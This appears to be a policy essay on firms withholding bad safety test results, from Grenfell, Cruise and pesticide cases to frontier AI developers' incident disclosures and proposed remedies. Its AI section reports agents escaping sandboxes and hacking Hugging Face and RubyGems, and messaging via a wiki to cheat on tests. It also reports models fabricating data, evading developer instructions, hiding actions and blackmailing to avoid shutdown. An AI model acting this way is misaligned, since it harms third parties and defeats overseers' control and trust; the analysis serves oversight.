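In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The main reason it spread so quickly was the cladding, made of panels with a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Arconic made the panels in France. Builders could rivet them on flat or, as at Grenfell Tower, have them folded into "cassettes" that hung from rails.

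The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how a French laboratory burned the riveted and cassette versions of the panel for Arconic in December 2004. The riveted version appeared to reach Class B, a European fire rating. Arconic's Claude Wehrle wrote in a 2016 email that the company had achieved this by "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing heat at more than 400 kilowatts. It wrote in its report that the results could not be used but gave an idea of how the product would behave in a fire.

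Arconic treated the cassette test as a rogue result. It expected cassettes to burn less than riveted panels because they had fewer exposed edges. The European method calls for at least three specimens, so the company could easily have checked, but it ran no more cassette tests at the time. It told customers that the panels were Class B whether riveted or in cassette form. The inquiry found that by 2011, after further tests, Arconic knew very well that the bad result was representative.

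Arconic also withheld the result from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body whose certificates builders relied on. On its application form, the BBA asked for all relevant data from the previous three years. Arconic completed the form in February 2007 but listed neither of the French tests, which were just over two years old. The contract it signed the next month required it to disclose any available test data. In May, a BBA project manager asked for fire data on the standard panel, and Wehrle sent only the riveted result, calling it "the fire reaction certificate for our product".

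Wehrle later argued that the cassette test covered only one specimen and wasn't a valid classification report, and that the BBA could have asked for any other data it needed. The inquiry rejected both arguments because the contract covered all test data, whether or not it came from a valid classification report, and the BBA couldn't ask about a test it had never heard of. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the difference between the two versions. Wehrle declined to give oral evidence, so the inquiry relied on his written statement and company documents. After the report came out, Arconic denied misleading any certification body.

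The BBA made mistakes of its own. The French classification report stated that Class B applied only to the riveted version, but the BBA didn't ask for separate data on cassettes. In January 2008 it certified the panel without limiting the certificate to the riveted version. Arconic sent that certificate to Grenfell's cladding contractor in April 2014.

Insulation makers misled their customers too. The inquiry found that Celotex, whose foam was on the tower, had "embarked on a dishonest scheme", Inside Housing reported. Celotex passed a large fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards, which it then did not mention in its marketing. Its competitor Kingspan misled the market by not revealing the limitations of its product, according to Global Insulation. The inquiry also criticised three bodies involved in testing and certification, including the BBA, according to Housing Today's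 *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*.

Even after the fire, Arconic argued that a French law barred it from giving the inquiry many of its records, because the inquiry was a foreign proceeding. Police obtained documents from its French offices through two European Investigation Orders and passed them to the inquiry. Claude Schmidt, who gave evidence for Arconic, accepted that the cassette result would probably have stayed secret without the fire.

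### Cruise: the regulator had the video

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran her over and stopped. Because its sensors didn't detect her underneath, it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, employees described the crash to officials in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the relevant part didn't play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although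 it had to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but its follow-up report, ten days after the crash, still didn't mention the dragging.

Cruise admitted to filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, although an employee might have thought that sending the video made a written account unnecessary. As with the Nimrod, the checkers had the evidence, but the company's own account gave them no reason to look for it.

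Liedtke (2024) reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department was investigating Cruise. By then California had revoked the company's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported that the regulator had imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met their conditions for three years.

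Losing the licence almost certainly cost Cruise far more than the $2 million in fines. But California officials also thought the cars were dangerous, so the licence might have been at risk even if Cruise had reported everything.

### Pesticides: how often does it happen?

The Nimrod, 737 MAX, Grenfell and Cruise cases are a biased sample. Investigators examined them because people had died or been badly hurt, and had no reason to examine a company that hid a bad result but had no accident. If one withheld result in a hundred leads to an accident and an inquiry, there are 99 others for every known scandal. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and can't be estimated from scandals alone. Looking only at scandals also makes withholding seem more dangerous than it usually is, because the harmless cases stay hidden.

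Measuring how often companies withhold tests requires a list of tests to check against what the regulator received. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, made this comparison for studies of whether a pesticide harms the developing brain. In these studies, laboratories give a pesticide to pregnant and nursing rats and then examine the brains and behaviour of their offspring. European law doesn't generally require a company to run one, but a company that has run one must include it when applying for EU approval of the pesticide, or justify leaving it out.

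The idea came from a single case. Mie and Rudén (2022), in *What you don’t know can still hurt you*, had found that a 2001 study of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate was missing from the companies' EU application. For the 2023 paper, they worked as follows:

1. They collected brain studies that companies had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency, using only full studies that followed official test guidelines.
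2. They kept those for farm pesticides whose latest EU application they could read, which left 35 studies.
3. They checked whether each study appeared in that application.
4. If it didn't, they searched later EU documents to find out whether and how the authorities had learned of it.

The applications included 26 of the 35 studies. The researchers couldn't find a justification for leaving out any of the other 9, or 26%. If the 35 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share left out would be about 14% to 42%.

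The true rate could be higher, because a study that a company had hidden from both the American and the European authorities wouldn't be among the 35. On the other hand, some of the nine cases are less clear than the total suggests. For three of them, the company that paid for the study wasn't among the latest applicants, who may not have had it. One of these studies, on the insecticide ethoprophos, was missing from a 2016 application by a different company, but EU authorities had already evaluated it in 2005. (They had found no effects on behaviour, whereas an American evaluation from the same year found effects at every dose.)

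Some of the missing studies mattered. Three had consequences once regulators saw them:

- The study of the insecticide abamectin led regulators to lower the dose they considered safe and restrict some uses. Its maker, Syngenta, had the first results in 2005, three years before the EU originally approved the substance.
- The ethoprophos study contributed to the EU's decision not to renew that insecticide's approval.
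- A study of a third insecticide, pymetrozine, contributed to its classification as a suspected danger to reproduction.

Four more of the missing studies could plausibly affect safety limits or hazard classifications, one had no effect, and the researchers knew too little about the last to judge. They didn't compare the results of the missing studies with those of the 26 that companies had submitted, so their count doesn't show that companies withheld studies because the results were bad.

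Bayer and Syngenta had each paid for three of the nine studies. Both companies told journalists in 2023 that they had submitted everything the rules required at the time. But the legal texts that Mie and Rudén quote refer to "the studies conducted", which includes voluntary studies and those done for another country's regulator, as well as compulsory ones.

Industry had disputed the researchers' work before. *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"* answered an earlier paper that called company studies of the insecticide chlorpyrifos misleading. The letter pointed out that regulators in the United States, Australia, Canada and the EU had reviewed and accepted the main study. That argument doesn't apply to a study that the EU's regulators never received.

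The full study can also matter when a company has supplied a summary. In five of the six cases that the researchers could compare, regulators concluded that the results showed more harm than the company's laboratory had reported. In four of those five, regulators set the highest dose with no harmful effect lower than the laboratory had. In the fifth, they chose the same dose but identified a more serious effect above it.

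EU or national authorities had already learned of four of the missing studies, and Mie and Rudén alerted them to the other five. The glyphosate study was by then about 21 years old. The researchers knew of no company that had been penalized. By contrast, the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline accepted a fine of about $243 million in 2012 for failing to give the American drug regulator safety data on a diabetes medicine. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the EU's food safety authority of new pesticide studies before they begin, but the rule doesn't cover older studies.

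### Which duty would have caught each case?

Few of these cases depended on an outright lie. The clearest example is Arconic's claim that its cassettes were Class B, which a ban on false statements would cover. Most of the other withholding was by omission, and BAE's omission concerned unfinished work.

| Case | What went wrong | Duty that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Unfinished assessment, then an omission at handover | Not to mislead by omission; to list unfinished work |
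| 737 MAX, simulator test | Omission | Candour, or a required list of test results |
| 737 MAX, pilot training | Failure to correct what the FAA had been told | Not to mislead by omission |
| Arconic | Omission and false claims | Contract already required disclosure |
| Cruise | Omission | Required contents of the report |
| Pesticides | Omission, for unknown reasons | EU law already required disclosure |

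Boeing's ten-second test is the best argument here for a duty of candour. A ban on false statements would cover it only if Boeing had made a claim that the result contradicted. The American nuclear rule on information a company has identified as significant for public safety would probably have covered it, because Boeing would have struggled to argue that it hadn't noticed the significance of a result its own test pilot called catastrophic.

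The same nuclear rule might not have helped in the Nimrod case. BAE left hazard H73 unclassified, so it could have said that it had never identified the hazard as significant. The defence standard requires that readers be able to trace counter-evidence from the safety case report, but this might not have helped either, because anyone who read far enough could apparently have found the open hazards. A better rule for this case would have required BAE to state on the first page how many hazards it hadn't finished assessing and to name the ones that could destroy the aircraft.

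Cruise was easier to prosecute because its crash report had to include specific information. Prosecutors could cite the instruction to describe what happened after the crash, so they didn't have to argue about what a reader would have inferred from the omission. A prosecutor would have much less to cite in a case about the summaries that California requires from AI developers.

A stricter duty would probably have changed little for Arconic and the pesticide companies, because their existing duties already covered the missing tests. The BBA's contract let it suspend or withdraw the certificate if Arconic broke the terms, but the BBA had no way of knowing that Arconic had broken them. The certificate was still in use when the tower burned.

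## What have frontier AI developers disclosed and left out?

In September 2026, outside researchers twice traced strange activity on other people's websites to AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was training or testing. OpenAI confirmed both times that the agents were its own. It had not told the public about either incident or reported either to the EU's AI Office. But that summer it had published a long and unflattering account of a more serious incident, and it soon added six reports of other misbehaviour by its models.

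### Promises and published failures, 2025 to early 2026

Outsiders use a company's safety framework to learn which tests and safeguards to expect, so omissions are harder to notice when the framework is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

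Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, so nobody can tell whether the company has kept its commitments. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, one of the few ways a company might discover that its staff had left a failed test out of a filing. The scores measure what companies promise, not what they do. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by one of the paper's co-authors.

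The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accuses four companies of evading, ignoring or weakening theirs. Gallagher sets out the allegations in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. According to Midas, this classification should have triggered the safeguards in OpenAI's framework against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust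 way to evaluate. Two outside critics found no ambiguity. OpenAI did disclose the weakness, but an official who read only the introduction would have thought that the safeguards met the standard.

The complaint about Google concerns tests that the public didn't see. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first told Midas that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that extra safety evaluations had cleared it for release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after Deep Think with a separate model card, and Midas suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google's second answer is accurate, it had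 relevant results that it did not publish.

xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Whatever one thinks of that answer, outsiders knew both the threshold and the score, so they could judge it for themselves.

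Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 but then wrote a separate framework to comply with it that is less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept voluntary. If SB 53's summaries need to cover only assessments under the compliance framework, Anthropic might never have to include a bad result from a test that only the voluntary policy called for.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Anthropic couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under it, but he is an insider describing a strong incentive to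 conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous, which is what an inability argument has to show.

#### Bad news about their own models

The same companies have published results that a self-interested developer might have withheld. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic reported that no model was egregiously misaligned but that all of them, including its own, behaved in concerning ways in simulated tests. It had limited access to OpenAI's models and couldn't use tests that required reading their private reasoning. The companies also shared results with each other before publication to avoid misunderstandings, so the testing was much more cooperative than adversarial.

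*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up on a 2025 report in which models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude, blackmailed a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. The new case studies include models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Anthropic staff also took part in this work. This is evidence of candour, although publishing a failure that competitors' models share probably harms a company less than publishing one that only its own model shows.

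OpenAI has also described models escaping their sandboxes, the isolated computers on which companies test them. Many seem to have escaped to announce that they had finished a task. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, pointed out that this is only "seemingly" good news, because a model that escaped for another reason might never have been noticed.

### The Hugging Face incident

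In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI found the agents' activity through a security alert on 19 July and connected the agents to the break-in the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

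On 23 July, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had also notified the EU, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. If OpenAI became aware of its agents' role on 20 July, it met the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. In early July, agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the system repaired, and the tests resumed. Within days, the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

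OpenAI probably owed the AI Office no incident report in May, because it knew of no serious harm then. But someone at the company had identified a way the agents could get out, which made it a known hazard, and the leaders who most needed to know about it didn't. A report based on what those leaders knew in early July could have been sincere and still left out the most important fact, that the company had already identified this way out.

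That fact is public because OpenAI published it. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), the company promised in July to publish a technical report but gave no date, and its president avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The report came out on 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement. METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the safety group Redwood Research published their own investigation of the alignment problems the same day, so readers didn't have to depend on OpenAI's account alone.

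The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The EU code has a gap here, because a model that never goes on the market may never have a Model Report. California's regular summaries of risk from internal use do cover such models.

It is less clear whether California's law required an incident report. Without a death or injury, the break-in would be reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls. The agent tried to hide its actions, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, and that might qualify as deception. The law's exclusion for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. California's attorney general and a group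 of Republican attorneys general from other states are investigating the incident, according to a Politico report relayed in 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*.

### Anthropic searches its old test runs

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The models were supposed to be in closed test environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the error occurred at Irregular, a company that ran tests with Anthropic.

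Anthropic announced the three cases on 30 July. The next day, according to The Indian Express, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. On this account, Anthropic withheld nothing from the regulator once it knew about the cases, but it doesn't seem to have noticed them until the search.

Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. The EU code requires at least five random samples for each relevant evaluation. If those samples came from the whole set, the chance of including any of the three incidents would be about 1 in 9,300. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an official would have to read about 88,000 runs. Regulators can't realistically find events this rare by sampling, so they depend on the developer to search its own records and report what it finds.

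Even a large search may not produce a final count. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during testing, so its earlier count of three was either incomplete or soon out of date.

### Two incidents that outsiders found

On 4 September, researchers published a report on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been using the site to pass each other messages and cheat on tests. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed this publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

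Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki episode for weeks and had kept it secret while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports OpenAI's explanation that the break-in was a security incident with a victim, while the wiki episode looked like a research finding.

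OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But messages on a disused wiki may not count as a serious incident, however alarming they are as evidence about the models. The code's incident deadlines don't cover research findings, even ones that should make a regulator doubt a safety case. Such findings belong in a Model Report, but only if the company has to write or update one.

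The second discovery came a week later, when three of the four researchers behind the wiki report published evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, on 11 May. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, reports that the agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw. The researchers couldn't tell whether the theft succeeded. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*.

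OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Much of this is compatible with what the researchers found, since an agent can break into a server to read a public web page. OpenAI was describing the agents' tasks, while the researchers were mainly describing the methods.

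On 18 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on RubyGems, though the AI Office already knew about the attack and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki episode either. Earlier that month the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, and notes that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. If the attempt to steal credentials failed, OpenAI could argue that RubyGems was a near miss, which the code doesn't require companies to report separately.

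#### Did OpenAI know about RubyGems?

According to the researchers, OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possible explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, months later and after two similar incidents, or it knew and chose to say nothing.

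A little evidence supports the first. The timeline OpenAI published in August begins on 12 May, the day after the attack started, and doesn't mention RubyGems. A company that knew about the attack and expected others to uncover it would have had good reason to include it. But the timeline was about the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI might have thought RubyGems didn't belong in it.

The two explanations call for different remedies, because a larger fine might deter a company from hiding an attack but would do much less about an attack the company hasn't found.

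| Incident | What the developer knew | What it told the AI Office | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July, though one team had seen warning signs in May | Notified it by 23 July | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Apparently nothing until it searched old runs | Told the Commission before going public | Anthropic announced them on 30 July |
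| Wiki | Leaders reportedly knew for weeks | No report | Researchers published on 4 September |
| RubyGems | Unclear | No formal report by 18 September | Researchers published on 11 September |

The wiki episode is the clearest case of withholding, because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it and told neither the regulator nor the public. It is also the case the law was least likely to cover.

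### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on earlier cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported that the company admitted its past disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited to combine several cases or to include them in a new model's system card.

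Some of the six reports are damaging. An unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it used to continue its work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up the earnings figures it was looking for when it couldn't get them.

The oldest case dates from October 2025, eleven months before the public heard about it. OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, which suggests it may not have noticed this one until long after it happened.

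Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate it further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators consider what happened, what remains unknown, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the matter to senior leadership.

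A case goes onto one of three tracks:

- If it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is twelve business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, there is no fixed timetable. This track is mainly for complex cases that involve third parties.

The deadlines are therefore strictest for the cases least likely to have hurt anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone onto the slowest track, and the RubyGems incident probably would have too. The company may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it doesn't have to, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. In July it announced its role in the break-in within a day of tracing it, much faster than the framework would have required.

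The framework also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion over what to publish. It doesn't require a report on every unusual output, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes, and the company says it still wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. For now, it says it leans towards transparency when a case's importance is uncertain. That would favour publishing something like the wiki episode, but OpenAI's own employees apply the rule, and such a report would embarrass the company.

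According to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*, OpenAI warned that the six reports don't cover every case it knows about or is still investigating, and that they don't show how often its models misbehave. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI published six cases out of seven or six out of 600. A regulator would learn much more from a count of flagged cases, with the number on each track and the number OpenAI decided not to publish. Disclosing those figures would reveal almost nothing sensitive.

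The framework is for public disclosure and doesn't replace OpenAI's legal duties. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on model reporting and on reporting critical safety incidents externally. OpenAI also says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Axios that OpenAI had acted voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards, and that he hoped the framework would inform future regulation.

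### The AI Office asks for more

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

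If the Commission had asked OpenAI in August how many incidents there had been, the company would have had to mention the wiki or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. The answer would still have left out the RubyGems attack if OpenAI really hadn't noticed it, unless the question prompted a search as thorough as Anthropic's.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law, and the public can't read what the companies told it.

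#### Does the AI Act cover tests at all?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the summer's incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during internal tests. If they are right, OpenAI's July notification was voluntary, and the company had no duty under the Act to report the RubyGems incident.

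A Commission official has answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Bloomberg's sources gave a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would cover more cases, because a company can assess a risk badly even if no model leaves the test environment.

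The exemption is also easier to claim for some models than for others. OpenAI says agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident and copied private data from the platform into a public dataset. EFE distinguishes Sol from the other, more advanced model, which it describes as still in pre-release, so Sol was probably already on sale. If so, it would be hard to argue that Sol was only a research project.

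Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Under the Commission official's reading, the duty to report begins only when a model escapes and has effects in the EU. If an agent broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet but was caught before it attacked anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it. OpenAI's staff saw roughly this in late May, when a warning might still have prevented the break-in.

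## What makes withholding harder?

A fine deters a developer from withholding a result only if someone might find the omission. Regulators in several fields have tried to make that more likely. Some make companies announce tests in advance, hand over raw data or open their records to outsiders. Others protect employees who come forward, or are more lenient with companies that admit what they withheld.

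### Registering tests before they start

The EU's rule that companies must announce new pesticide studies in advance also covers food additives. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, a company must tell the European Food Safety Authority the title, scope, laboratory and planned dates of each study it commissions or carries out to support an application. Laboratories in the EU must also notify the authority, so a company can't easily hide a study without the laboratory's help.

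The regulation punishes breaches with delay. If an application relies on a study that the company failed to announce without good reason, the application is invalid. The company can announce the study and apply again, but officials wait six months before they start checking the new application. A similar wait applies if the company announced a study and then left it out of the application. For the AI company that would lose $250 million from a one-month delay, six months would cost $1.5 billion, nearly as much as the largest EU fine it could face. But this penalty wouldn't work for frontier models, because they don't need approval before sale.

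The best-known evidence that a register exposes missing results comes from antidepressant trials. Drug companies had to register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any trials they meant to use to support an application, so the agency had the results whether or not a journal published them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs with the published versions.

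| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who relied on journals would have seen 51 antidepressant trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA, which also had data on the unpublished trials, considered only 51% of the full set positive. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how often companies had withheld papers and how often journals had rejected them.

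In a 2022 follow-up on four newer drugs, the same researchers found that journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 negative trials, a much larger share than before. In the meantime, journals and then American law had begun to require public registration of trials. That probably helped, though the scandal over missing trials may also have made companies more careful.

Developers may run an AI test thousands of times, which is too many runs to register by hand. A developer could instead register a plan stating which tasks, tools and model versions it would use, how many attempts it would allow and when it would void a run. Its testing software could then log every run automatically, including voided ones. This would take little effort and would help honest developers. In the model of hidden tests, a developer can't prove that it never ran a test, but a trustworthy log would be good evidence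 that it didn't.

Such a register has two loopholes. First, a developer could rehearse a test in private and register it only if the model did well. Drug companies can rarely afford to rehearse a large trial, but many AI tests take only an afternoon. Second, the EU's rule covers only studies meant to support an application, and the second team never meant its 22 solved tasks to support anything. A rule for AI would have to cover every run of certain dangerous-capability tests, whatever its purpose. Even then, an in-house test involves no outside laboratory that could reveal it.

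### Raw samples

A score can leave out a lot that is obvious from the transcripts, such as a model remarking that its task looks like a test. If 10% of transcripts show a problem, a random sample of five (the EU code's minimum) has a 59% chance of missing it (0.9^5), while a sample of fifty has a 0.5% chance (0.9^50).

The number of transcripts officials need for a 95% chance of catching a problem is roughly 3 divided by the problem's frequency. They need about 30 for a problem that occurs in 10% of transcripts, 300 for one in 1%, and 3,000 for one in 0.1%.

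It also matters who draws the sample. A developer that disliked its first five transcripts could draw five more. If 10% of transcripts show a problem, each sample of five has a 59% chance of including none of them, so the developer has a 93% chance of getting such a sample within three draws. With samples of 50, it would need about 134 draws to have an even chance of getting one. The regulator can prevent this by getting a numbered list of all the transcripts and choosing the numbers itself.

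Raw records can show that a company's summary is wrong. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) used company records to reanalyse a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. The original paper had presented the trial as a success, but the reanalysis found that the drug did no better than a placebo and caused more harm. However, checking the case forms for just a third of the patients took about 1,000 hours. Transcripts from AI agents can also be very long, and a regulator that used another model to read them would have to trust that model.

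Even complete transcripts of the reported run wouldn't include the 22 solved tasks. Officials might notice that Model M had no debugging tool and ask whether anyone had tried one, but they would still be relying on the developer to answer honestly.

### The regulator's own tests and questions

An official with access to Model M could give it a debugging tool and ten attempts at each task, and would probably see it solve about 22 of them. The official would then know the important fact without hearing of the second team.

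The European Commission's power to demand access to AI models took effect only in August 2026. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about its Mythos model but had not offered access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

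When officials retest a model, they will find only what they think to look for. They may also get a different version from the one that failed, or the model may recognise the test and behave better. Some evidence is also hard to recreate. For example, no retest would have reproduced Model N's near miss with the hospital's server.

Testing is also expensive. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs secure systems, technical skill, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence before it can handle safety information well. They expect this to take governments significant time and talent. Access to a powerful model is also a security risk, since someone could steal or misuse the model.

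Demanding documents takes fewer resources, and it can uncover a hidden test if officials don't rely on the developer's own categories. For example, they could ask for records kept for other purposes, such as computing bills or access logs from machines used for hacking tests, and compare them with the tests in the Model Report. A large run that appears in the logs but not in the report needs an explanation, but a small run like the second team's might go unnoticed among a big company's bills.

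A person who can go to prison for an incomplete answer, as under Britain's law on self-driving cars, has a good reason to ask colleagues what they know.

### Evaluators who report to the government

Evaluators who work for a developer usually report their findings to the developer, which decides what to pass on. Two proposals in Washington would change this for the largest AI companies.

#### The FRONTIER Act

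The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each "very large" developer to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. A developer counts as very large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The verifier could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. It would have to report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't have the report toned down first. The report would have to describe any material restriction the developer placed on the verifier's access.

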